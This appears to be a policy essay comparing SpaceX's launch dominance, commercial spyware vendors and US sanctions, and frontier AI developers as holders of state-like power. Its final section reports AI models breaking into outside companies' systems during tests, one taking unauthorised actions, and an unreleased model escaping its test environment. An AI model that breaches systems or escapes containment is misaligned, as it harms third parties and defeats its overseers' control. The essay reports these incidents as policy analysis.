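How long a government can wait for a launch depends on the payload. A ministry can often wait an extra year for a new satellite if the old one still works, but astronauts on the space station need supplies and a way home. According to *A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik, 2026), Falcon 9 is the only American rocket now taking crew and cargo there, so the government's dependence is most acute at the station.

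### The threats of June 2025

On 5 June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule. Musk, who had left his post as a White House adviser days earlier, withdrew his threat within hours.

Trump could have carried out part of his threat, because US government contracts normally let an agency cancel for its own convenience if it pays for the work done so far. But the government would have struggled to find anyone else to do the work. Boeing's Starliner, the other crew capsule NASA had paid for, had returned from its first crewed mission in 2024 without its two astronauts, who came home in a Dragon in March 2025. NASA could have asked Russia for more seats on Soyuz, with some political difficulty. The Pentagon's main alternative was Vulcan, ULA's new rocket, whose first military mission was still two months away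 when Trump made the threat. That mission was planned for 12 August (Albon, 2025, *New 'Vulcan' rocket to fly first military mission next week*).

Musk could have grounded Dragon at once, and NASA could not have flown the capsule without SpaceX. But he would have broken contracts, risked a lawsuit and given every government customer a reason to look for another supplier. SpaceX also needs federal licences to launch, and its Florida pads are on federal land. The government could therefore have stopped Starlink launches, which would have hurt SpaceX far more than losing NASA's business. Doing so would also have grounded the rocket the government itself needed.

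Each side could therefore have seriously damaged the other, but NASA would have felt the loss of Dragon within months, while SpaceX could have lived for some time on Starlink's income. Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude that the state can court SpaceX's cooperation "but not command" it. That is a fair description of Dragon, though the quarrel lasted only a few hours and doesn't show what either man would have done in a long one. The government kept buying from SpaceX afterwards, in larger amounts.

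### Paying for a second supplier

Two months before the quarrel, the Space Force had committed to using its buying power more deliberately. It expected to order 84 national security launches between fiscal years 2025 and 2029, nearly twice as many as in the previous round, and divided them into two groups, which it calls lanes.

Lane 1 covers about 30 missions that can tolerate more risk, and companies compete for each order. Lane 2 covers about 54 missions with the most demanding satellites. The Space Force guaranteed Lane 2 work to three suppliers at fixed prices, as it announced in *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025). The third was Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos.

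| Supplier | Lane 2 missions | Share of missions | Expected value | Average per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | 52% | $5.92 billion | $212 million |
| ULA | 19 | 35% | $5.37 billion | $282 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | 13% | $2.39 billion | $341 million |

A buyer interested only in price would have given SpaceX more. The gap in price per mission was even wider in the first year's orders. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, assigned seven missions to SpaceX for $845.8 million and two to ULA for $427.6 million, or about $121 million each against $214 million. Some of the difference may reflect heavier satellites or harder orbits, but the command published only totals, so the missions can't be compared individually.

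Lane 1 does not guarantee any company a share of the work. The Space Force opened it in June 2024 with up to $5.6 billion to spend and three eligible companies (Albon 2024, *Space Force picks three firms to compete for $5.6B in launch contracts*). It added Rocket Lab and Stoke Space in March 2025, then Impulse Space and Relativity in July 2026.

SpaceX still kept winning orders. In January 2026 it won nine missions for $739 million, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *SpaceX Sweeps Another Round of Space Force's More Commercial-Like Launch Orders*. Two more followed in the spring for $178.5 million, and in July the Space Force ordered 18 Falcon 9 launches for $1.6 billion, announced in *Space Force Awards Task Orders to Launch Space Based Sensing and Targeting Capabilities*. The three rounds totalled 29 launches and about $2.5 billion. The contract database HigherGov lists a single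 bid for one December 2025 order worth up to $254.8 million, although the competition was formally full and open.

### The rivals' record

The guaranteed shares in Lane 2 protect the government only if the other suppliers can launch. Vulcan flew once in 2025, though the Space Force had hoped at the start of the year to launch 11 missions on it, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX, Blue Origin, ULA win Space Force contracts worth up to $13.7B*.

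*Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (Smith, 2026) reports that ULA's Vulcan rocket performed as planned on its first flight, in January 2024, and its third, the military mission of August 2025. On the second and fourth flights, nozzles on the strap-on boosters malfunctioned. The rocket's core made up for the lost thrust and delivered the payloads, but ULA spent nine months on repairs after the fourth flight, in February 2026. The fifth flight, on 15 November 2026, failed ten minutes after lift-off and lost 40 Amazon satellites. It was ULA's first total failure. ULA's early findings suggested that too little fuel had reached the engines, a different problem from the nozzles.

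Blue Origin has no working alternative yet. Its large rocket, New Glenn, exploded on the launch pad in May 2026, and the company hopes to fly it again in January. New Glenn must then complete its certification flights before it can carry the Pentagon's most valuable satellites. ULA cannot easily return to older rockets, because it flew its last Delta IV in 2024 and Boeing has booked the six remaining Atlas Vs for Starliner.

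In October 2026 the Space Force moved six launches from ULA to SpaceX while ULA's Vulcan rocket was grounded, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). SpaceX was covering for the second supplier that should make it easier to cope if SpaceX itself fails. Smith reports that the Space Force means to give ULA some of SpaceX's later missions in exchange, so that each company ends up with the same number. That would preserve ULA's income and help it survive as a supplier, but for now SpaceX is the only one of the three suppliers with a rocket ready for these missions.

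### A supplier with other plans

SpaceX intends to stop selling Falcon 9, the rocket that the government relies on. Musk confirmed in August 2026 that the company would wind down Falcon 9 once Starship, its much larger successor, was flying reliably several times a week. Dominik reports that SpaceX already refuses new bookings for Falcon 9 launches after 2028, although after that date it will still fly some missions it has already sold.

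Most customers cannot yet use Starship as a substitute. SpaceX caught a returning Starship in November, an important step towards reusing the whole vehicle. But by late October it had put payloads into orbit only once, and its release mechanism suits wide, flat satellites like Starlink's. A version for other customers is expected, but no date has been published. NASA plans to reduce its dependence on Dragon by replacing it with Starliner capsules launched on Vulcan, but Vulcan is now grounded.

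Even before Vulcan's November failure, Quilty Space projected a shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030, worst in 2028. The Space Force says it buys from several providers so that no single change of rocket harms national security, and it expects its missions to resume within months. It may be right, but that schedule depends on quick repairs at two companies that have missed earlier target dates.

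The retirement is a good example of structural power in Strange's sense, because SpaceX's choice of rocket changes what armies, scientists and rival satellite companies can launch.

SpaceX also needs government money less than it once did. It listed its shares in 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.8 trillion. Dominik attributes most of that value to the company's AI business, including planned data centres in orbit, which Starship is supposed to launch. The listing gives SpaceX another source of capital and gives many more people a financial interest in its freedom to operate. Reform of the East India Company took so long partly because some members of Parliament held shares in it.

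### China's state-owned launcher

China's launch market is about as concentrated as America's. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) held 93 per cent of it in 2025. Marcuzzi and Terzi compare CASC to the Portuguese and French trading companies, in which the crown was a leading investor. The Chinese government depends on CASC's engineers and factories, but it doesn't need a private owner's consent to launch, and it can replace a manager who refuses.

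China's launch industry has grown rapidly under state ownership, from 53 successful launches in 2021 to 91 in 2025. That is more than the United States made in 2025, excluding Starlink flights. The comparison slightly overstates China's lead because its total includes launches for its own satellite networks, and launch counts do not measure the size or cost of each launch. Observers widely credit private incentives for the pace of American launch, so a US government that adopted state ownership could lose some of the speed that made SpaceX worth depending on.

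Market share alone is therefore a poor guide to who is in control. Although SpaceX and CASC have nearly identical shares, only SpaceX could credibly threaten to withdraw a crew capsule from its government.

### What buying power achieved

NASA's purchases changed what American industry could do, largely as NASA intended. They did not keep the market competitive, though Marcuzzi and Terzi describe COTS as a deliberate attempt to do that too. The two aims conflicted because fixed-price competition rewards the cheapest reliable rocket, and each contract SpaceX won gave it more flights to make its rocket cheaper and more reliable. The Space Force has kept ULA and Blue Origin in military launch mainly by reserving missions for them.

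The Space Force acted early compared with governments that dealt with the chartered companies, dividing up its launches before any supplier had refused to fly a military mission. But it was relying on rockets that were still new. When it signed the contracts, Vulcan had flown twice, with a booster fault on the second flight, and New Glenn was not yet certified. An earlier start would have helped more than a larger contract, because extra money cannot quickly produce a record of successful flights.

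Whether the effect lasts will depend on how much SpaceX wants the government's business. Marcuzzi and Terzi liken procurement to the renewal of a charter, and recommend that governments attach conditions on competition and access to data while public demand still shapes the market. That opportunity is shrinking, as SpaceX's outside customers, public and private, accounted for only about a quarter of Falcon 9 flights in 2025. The government still has some leverage. Dinner expects few Falcon 9 missions after 2028, but says they will probably include NASA's crew and cargo flights. An agency can hold SpaceX to missions it has already bought, but it cannot use those contracts to make the company keep selling Falcon 9.

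Buying from three suppliers has cost the state modestly more than buying from one. If SpaceX had taken all 54 Lane 2 missions at its own average price, the bill would have been about $11.4 billion instead of $13.7 billion. The difference is about $2.25 billion over five years of orders, and the US government spent $77 billion on space in 2025 alone. The true premium could be smaller, because a sole supplier could have raised its prices. Delay is harder to value, since satellites that waited for Vulcan could have flown sooner on Falcon 9, but the policy did not reduce SpaceX's own capability.

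## Cyber-offence vendors: selling a state's power to other states

The US government could not ground SpaceX without stranding its own satellites and astronauts. It has been freer to act against the companies that sell hacking tools to governments, because American intelligence agencies build their own. But the best-known vendors are foreign, so it cannot simply withdraw their licences. Instead, it has used their need for American technology, banks and investors as leverage, while American technology companies have sued them.

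### A service that needs constant renewal

Spyware gives its operator remote access to a phone or computer without the owner's consent. The operator can read messages, copy files, and switch on the camera and microphone. Some products work only if the target opens a link. The most expensive kind, called zero-click, needs no action by the target. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, and Intellexa, a network of companies with a base in Greece, sells Predator. Two other Israeli firms, Paragon (which makes Graphite) and Candiru, sell similar tools.

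Besides writing the software, a vendor may research flaws in phones, manage the systems that control infected devices, and train the customer's staff, according to *Markets matter*, the Atlantic Council's case study of Intellexa. Phone makers fix the flaws they discover, so the customer needs a regular supply of new ones. A spyware vendor therefore has more control over its product after delivery than a missile manufacturer does, because the spyware will soon fail if the vendor stops updating it.

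A vendor will sometimes drop a government customer. Paragon cut ties with its Italian customers in early 2025 after a scandal over spying on journalists and activists, according to *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). In effect, a private company decided to take an intelligence tool away from agencies of a large European state.

Such a refusal matters less when other vendors want the business. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, describe an Egyptian opposition politician whose phone was infected with Pegasus and Predator at the same time. A government can find a second spyware vendor far more easily than a second launch company, which weakens any sanctions against the first vendor.

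### Who sells and who buys

Some of the industry's leading figures came from government service. A former Israeli military officer headed Intellexa (Madhani, 2024, *U.S. sanctions spyware company and executives who targeted American journalists, government officials*). In 2021 three former members of the US military and intelligence services reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department over allegations that their work for DarkMatter, a company in the United Arab Emirates, broke export-control and computer-crime laws. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2024), a survey of the market, also identified founders who had set up one vendor after another, so their skills can outlast any one company.

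The US National Security Agency, Israel's Unit 8200 and their Chinese and Russian counterparts do their own offensive cyber work. Many other governments have too little in-house capacity, which the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) gives as one reason they turn to the open market. Buying spares a government from recruiting and training its own hackers, and the vendor supplies upgrades and support afterwards.

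Researchers and officials have counted the buyers in different ways.

| Count | Period | Governments | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein's first inventory | Up to December 2020 | At least 65 | Spyware |
| Feldstein and Kot | 2011 to 2023 | At least 74 | Spyware and digital forensics |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Ten years to 2023 | Over 80 | Spyware |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Up to April 2026 | Around 100 | Intrusion software |

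Digital forensics tools extract data from phones the police already hold, so the rise from 65 to 74 partly reflects a wider definition. The British figures come from SC Media's *State-purchased spyware prevalent* and SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). All four counts include governments that bought a tool once and may have stopped using it, so the totals could keep rising even if use fell. The counts still show that the capability has spread far beyond the few states that can build it.

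Of the 74 governments in Feldstein and Kot's inventory, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. Fifty-six had bought from firms based in or connected to Israel.

Some customers have used the tools against serious criminals. Mexican authorities reportedly used Pegasus in the operation to capture the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán (*United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology*, 2022). But Mexico's government also used it against journalists and human rights lawyers. Investigators found Pegasus on the phones of people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist Saudi agents murdered in 2018.

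In 2021 a consortium of news organisations obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected. Reporters identified more than 1,000 of the people on it, including over 600 politicians and officials. Technical examination confirmed hacking in only dozens of cases, and the list does not prove that all the phones were hacked. But it included three presidents and ten prime ministers, which is why spyware is a matter of foreign policy as well as policing.

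### American restrictions, 2021 to 2024

On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List. It found that they had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. The department would normally refuse licences to supply the two firms with controlled technology. Huawei and other Chinese companies were already on the list, but the press was surprised that it now included firms from a close ally. The US government told Israel's defence ministry, which licenses NSO's exports, less than an hour before the announcement.

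The listing did not freeze the two firms' money or stop Americans from investing in them.

President Biden next used the government's position as a customer, issuing an executive order in March 2023 that prohibited federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses risks to national security. Access Now (2026), a digital rights group, cites the order in a court brief it filed with ten other organisations. Agencies could still buy spyware from vendors they judged safe, which made a clean reputation in Washington commercially valuable to vendors.

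The Commerce Department added Intellexa to the Entity List in July 2023. The Treasury went further on 5 March 2024, when it sanctioned two people and five companies connected with Intellexa, freezing any assets they had in the United States and barring Americans from doing business with them. The Treasury said in *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) that their spyware had targeted Americans, including government officials, journalists and policy experts. It had never before sanctioned a spyware organisation, according to Axios' *Treasury sanctions Intellexa spyware consortium in unprecedented move* (2024).

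In September 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five more people and the Aliada Group, a company in the British Virgin Islands. ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions* reports that American officials accused Aliada of enabling tens of millions of dollars in transactions.

*Sanctions for Spyware* (Fidler, 2024) argues that financial and travel sanctions can hurt software companies more than export controls do, because such companies depend less on physical goods. Sanctions can also target the people who own and run a vendor, who are harder to replace than a registered company. But Fidler accepts that sanctions have little effect on someone with no American assets and no wish to visit the United States. Officials who want to punish a vendor for a particular abuse also have to link its software to it, and the technical evidence is often inconclusive.

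### What happened to the vendors

Within months of NSO's blacklisting, its incoming chief executive resigned, and by early 2022 the company was in danger of defaulting on its debts and was considering a sale. Two American funds interested in buying it discussed shutting down Pegasus. In March 2023 Feldstein and Kot still described NSO as on the verge of bankruptcy and attributed this to the blacklisting. However, the blacklisting was probably not the only cause, since WhatsApp had been suing NSO since 2019, and the press investigation and a lawsuit by Apple came within months of the blacklisting.

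NSO survived the listing. More than three years later, in March 2025, Amnesty International published technical findings on the use of Pegasus against journalists in Serbia.

Intellexa also kept selling after the Treasury's first round of sanctions, as officials acknowledged when they announced the second. By then researchers had found signs of likely new customers in countries including Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2025 the use of Predator appeared to slow, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*, but operators were still deploying it in Iraq and probably Pakistan. A group of systems in Mozambique stayed active until at least late June. Use may have slowed less than it appeared, because Intellexa changed how it named its internet domains, which made them harder for researchers to find.

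Vendors can also escape attention by changing their names or moving. Candiru became Saito Tech, and the Italian firm Hacking Team became Memento Labs. NSO opened subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus to help sell its products. Feldstein and Kot cite this as an example of vendors setting up offices in EU countries that enforce export controls weakly. Some of these changes came before the American measures, so not all of them were attempts to escape those measures.

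Intellexa was hard even to identify, because "Intellexa Consortium" is a label that researchers and officials use for a set of companies with overlapping owners. The Atlantic Council found no company of that name in the registers it searched. The label covers a group of four companies and its alliance with five more around the French firm Nexa. Nexa, now called RB 42, told Panagiotopoulos that it had never designed or sold spyware and had no ownership links with Intellexa. Sanctions have to name particular people or companies, so a network like this one can move its business to an unlisted company.

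Middlemen make spyware sales even harder to trace and control. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) identifies ten resellers and brokers in Mexico alone. Some apparently wrote misleading contracts that hid both the product and its maker, NSO. According to *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), brokers have also enabled sales that regional export controls would otherwise have stopped.

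### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

US policy softened in 2025, though not in every case.

| Vendor | Main US restrictions | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Entity List, 2021 | American investors bought it in 2025 |
| Candiru | Entity List, 2021 | American firm Integrity Partners bought it in 2025 |
| Intellexa | Entity List, 2023; Treasury sanctions, 2024 | Treasury removed three executives from its list in December 2025 |
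| Paragon | None | American firm AE Industrial Partners bought it in 2024; US immigration agency revived its contract in 2025 |

Paragon had prepared for the American market from its earliest years. In 2019 it hired WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy co-founded by the future secretary of state Antony Blinken, to advise on its strategy and ethical commitments. It spent at least $380,000 on lobbying between 2023 and 2025. In 2024 it signed a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The agency reactivated the contract for drug trafficking cases in 2025, the same year that the Italian scandal damaged Paragon's reputation for ethics.

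At the end of December 2025, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Sara Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi, three people it had linked to Intellexa. According to the official explanation reported in *U.S. Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Executives Previously Linked to the Intellexa Company* (Apostol, 2025), the three had separated themselves from the consortium and the decision followed a routine administrative review. Lifting sanctions on people who have really left is sensible because it gives others a reason to leave. But Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told The Record that the public deserved to see the evidence. Four people and six companies from the 2024 rounds remained under sanctions, including Tal Dilian, whom the Treasury had called the architect of Intellexa's spyware.

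NSO has had less success in Washington. In May 2025, the US government rejected its attempt to get off the Entity List. The company confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had acquired it, but it was still on the list in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

Candiru's listing did not prevent its sale either. Integrity Partners bought the company for $30 million in April 2025, in a deal that the Israeli news site Calcalist described as a way to bypass American sanctions. A year later Candiru was still on the list. The listing bars Americans from supplying Candiru without a licence but not from buying it, which Graham and colleagues call a "critical enforcement gap". The Treasury's stricter sanctions would have blocked such a purchase.

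### WhatsApp's lawsuit and the claim to immunity

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued in California that October. NSO replied that the court had no power to hear the case because foreign governments had carried out the conduct in question. US law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits, and NSO argued that the protection should extend to their contractors.

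The argument would have let a private company borrow the one element of state power it lacked, legal authority. If the court had agreed, NSO could have used its customers' status as states to protect itself while keeping its profits and its freedom to choose whom to serve. A privateer's commission once gave the crew of a private ship similar protection, but the government that issued the commission had at least chosen to take responsibility for the crew.

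The federal appeals court for the western states unanimously rejected the claim in November 2021. It held that a company can have a foreign state's immunity only if it meets the definition of a foreign state in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which a private firm like NSO never does. The judges also noted that neither a court nor the State Department had ever given a foreign private corporation the immunity that protects foreign officials. NSO asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, but the case went ahead.

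In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer-crime laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO's system had sent messages through WhatsApp's servers in California 43 times in May 2019 (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

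That October, Hamilton ruled that the punitive award was excessive and limited it to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). This reduced the total to $4.4 million, or from about $120,000 to about $3,200 for each of the 1,400 devices. The hacking harmed WhatsApp's users more than the company, so WhatsApp's measurable losses were small, and a cap tied to those losses produced a small penalty. The final total is little more than twice the value of Paragon's one contract with ICE.

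The injunction that Hamilton issued at the same time could matter more. It bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts and from developing or selling technology that interacts with the service without permission, and it orders the company to destroy any code that depends on WhatsApp. It does not cover other messaging services or phone operating systems, which spyware vendors also exploit.

NSO has appealed the findings of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026. That month, NSO argued that reversing any part of the judgment should also cancel an award of legal fees (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).

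### The contempt ruling of October 2026

On 8 June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking the injunction and asked Hamilton to hold it in contempt. Meta said that WhatsApp had disrupted new attempts to trick users into opening malicious links. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, said in the group's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026) that NSO was treating American courts "as something to bypass".

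Hamilton denied the request on 16 October. WhatsApp had relied on a written statement from one Meta investigator, who attributed 23 new accounts to NSO because they resembled its earlier testing. The statement did not explain the match in enough detail for the court to check it. Contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", and Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail. She found that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation of the injunction, which leaves open whether NSO obeyed it.

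WhatsApp kept its methods secret because NSO and other hackers could use them to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Krapiva argues that demanding such disclosures will lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. That goes too far, since WhatsApp won the main case, but her concern about enforcement is reasonable. A court shouldn't punish a company based on a match that nobody outside Meta can examine, but a platform may reasonably give up a chance at a ruling to avoid showing hackers how it detects them.

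Individual victims have fared worse in court than technology companies. Between June 2020 and November 2021, Pegasus operators attacked journalists and other staff at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, at least 226 times. The journalists sued NSO in California and asked the court to order the company to identify the customer responsible. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 as "entirely foreign", and an appeals court later sent the case back for reconsideration.

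On 30 September 2026 the district court again dismissed the Salvadoran journalists' case because it lacked a sufficient connection to California (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). The journalists had argued that the attacks used infrastructure in the state. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents them, plans to appeal.

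### Whether sanctions shrank the trade or moved it

Feldstein and Kot argue that a vendor's collapse mostly creates an opening for its rivals. Hacking Team's products were in use in 41 countries in 2015, when a huge leak of its internal files crippled it. The German vendor FinFisher became insolvent and closed by March 2022, after German authorities raided it. Their government customers moved on to NSO, Candiru and Cytrox, the maker of Predator. Feldstein and Kot also describe a cheaper tier of suppliers that reuse freely available code, so pressure on the most sophisticated vendors could push some buyers towards cruder tools.

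Investors also seem to have kept funding spyware. Graham and colleagues counted 31 American investors in 2024, up from 11 in their earlier survey, which made the United States the largest source of investors in their sample. Most of the increase came while the Biden administration was still adding sanctions, so the change of president in January 2025 cannot explain it.

These figures are weaker evidence of growth than they appear. Graham and colleagues counted investors, not dollars, so 20 small investments would look the same as 20 large ones. They also assumed that a company was still operating in 2024 if they found neither recent activity nor proof that it had closed. This is a practical way to handle poor company records, but it makes a decline hard to detect. Some of the other additions to their survey were companies that had existed for years before researchers noticed them.

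The evidence that sanctions raised costs comes from individual companies. NSO nearly defaulted and has spent heavily on lobbying. Candiru hired a law firm and a lobbying firm to get off the Entity List, which suggests that the listing hurt the company. Paragon, which was never on the list, paid for advice on ethics and worked to stay in Washington's "good graces", as the trade publication Intelligence Online put it. The list may therefore have influenced Paragon too, although the firm was already seeking ethical advice two years before NSO was listed.

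The two views may both be right, because sanctions can ruin a vendor without reducing the number of governments that want to spy on phones. Contributors to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, observe that governments host the industry and buy from it as well as regulate it, and that it might not exist without their contracts. The available evidence suggests that the firms Washington singled out were harmed, but gives no sign that the trade as a whole has shrunk. Reliable figures on prices and the number of people targeted would be better evidence than counts of companies, but vendors and their customers keep both secret.

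A column in Lawfare argues, more hopefully, that US investment gives Washington a chance to exert more control over the industry, and that spyware is harmful only when governments abuse it. American owners are easier for American regulators to reach than a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, but they also have more influence in Washington. AE Industrial Partners, which owns Paragon, spent $1.1 million on lobbying in 2025. Candiru will be a useful test, because in April 2026 it was still unclear how its American ownership would affect the restrictions on it.

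### Blacklists and lawsuits compared

Blacklisting hurt NSO's finances sooner than it changed anyone's conduct. The US Commerce Department wanted to stop governments from using these tools against journalists, officials and dissidents, but a government that lost one supplier could go to another. WhatsApp wanted only to keep NSO off its own service, and it won a court order requiring this. Whether NSO has obeyed the order is still in dispute.

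The Commerce Department's action and WhatsApp's injunction both came late. Commerce acted five years after Citizen Lab reported in 2016 that the United Arab Emirates had used Pegasus against a human rights activist. The injunction came more than six years after the attack on WhatsApp's users. The 2023 executive order was more timely, because it set a rule for federal agencies before any of them was known to depend on Pegasus. The FBI had tested Pegasus but said it had not used the product in an investigation.

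The legal rulings look more durable than the sanctions. A president can remove a name from a sanctions list without changing any law, as the Treasury did for three people linked to Intellexa after less than two years. The immunity decision binds federal courts in the western United States, where many of the largest technology companies are based, whoever is president. The injunction applies to NSO regardless of who owns it, although enforcing it depends on WhatsApp being willing to produce the evidence. Neither the rulings nor the sanctions prevent experienced staff from starting again under a new name.

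The restrictions took almost no capability away from the United States, because its agencies could already do what NSO's customers paid for. The main drawback for the United States was a diplomatic quarrel with Israel. WhatsApp and Meta paid for the lawsuit. Restrictions would do more harm if an American agency came to rely on the vendor, as sanctions on Paragon, for example, could now interrupt ICE's investigations.

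## How far frontier AI developers fit the pattern

American agencies had their own hacking tools when Washington restricted NSO, but they have no comparable fallback in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, all train models at or near the frontier. AI developers resemble launch companies in some ways and spyware vendors in others, so each part of the definition (capacity, legal authority and the freedom to decide) needs its own evidence.

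### What the models can do

Hacking is the closest match to the definition, because breaking into well-defended foreign computers used to take a capable intelligence service. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's strongest public model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos, which is less restricted. A private company therefore decides who may use Mythos, much as a spyware vendor chooses its customers.

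In 2026 several developers' models broke into real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's models entered outside firms' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic reported two incidents in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini models had also entered companies' systems (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

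These incidents show skill, but not necessarily state-level skill, since criminal gangs also break into companies. An intelligence agency has the harder task of getting into one particular target, often a well-guarded one, and staying there unnoticed for months. However, nobody at the AI companies planned the break-ins, and the same models could presumably do more under expert direction.

The US government's reaction is further evidence, since governments don't usually ask to inspect commercial products such as office software. The Trump administration came into office favouring deregulation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, worries about cybersecurity had led the administration to arrange for officials to examine frontier models before release, though companies take part voluntarily.

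Intelligence agencies also long dominated cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. The US National Security Agency had supplied some numbers behind a widely used cryptographic standard without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that an internal Claude model had traced the numbers in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator, which human searchers had missed. This made a backdoor much less plausible. The model did not break any code, so the result is better evidence of research ability than of any new ability to uncover other people's secrets.

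Anyone who judges frontier AI developers by their public products will probably underestimate them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that built them, and that some might never be released. It argued that a company can widen its lead by using its best model to speed up its own research, and that it reveals less to competitors by keeping that model private. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend.

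The evidence is thinnest for SpaceX's models. In 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, a contract with the same $200 million ceiling as the other three developers' contracts. This shows official interest but is weak evidence of what the models can do. Even without its models, SpaceX would have a state-level capability through its rockets.

### Who sets the pace

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company delayed because it wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical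 employees from teams that advance the models' capabilities to safety projects.

The company will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research on making later models more capable, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Amodei calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and no official ordered or had to approve them.

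Nine months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had weakened its promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. When Anthropic later slowed down, no such promise required it to. Both decisions may have been sensible, but the public had no say in either.

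Anthropic and OpenAI had also interrupted training that summer, after the incidents in testing. OpenAI paused its frontier training when an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan counted Anthropic as the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, so Google had not announced one by early September.

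The effect of one company's delay is harder to judge. Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The two assessments are compatible. Six weeks is a long time for a company with close competitors, but those competitors can keep training, and Anthropic's own smaller experiments continue.

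Axios describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. A single AI developer can therefore set its own pace but has much less control over the industry's. SpaceX has more structural power here, as its plan to retire Falcon 9 shows.

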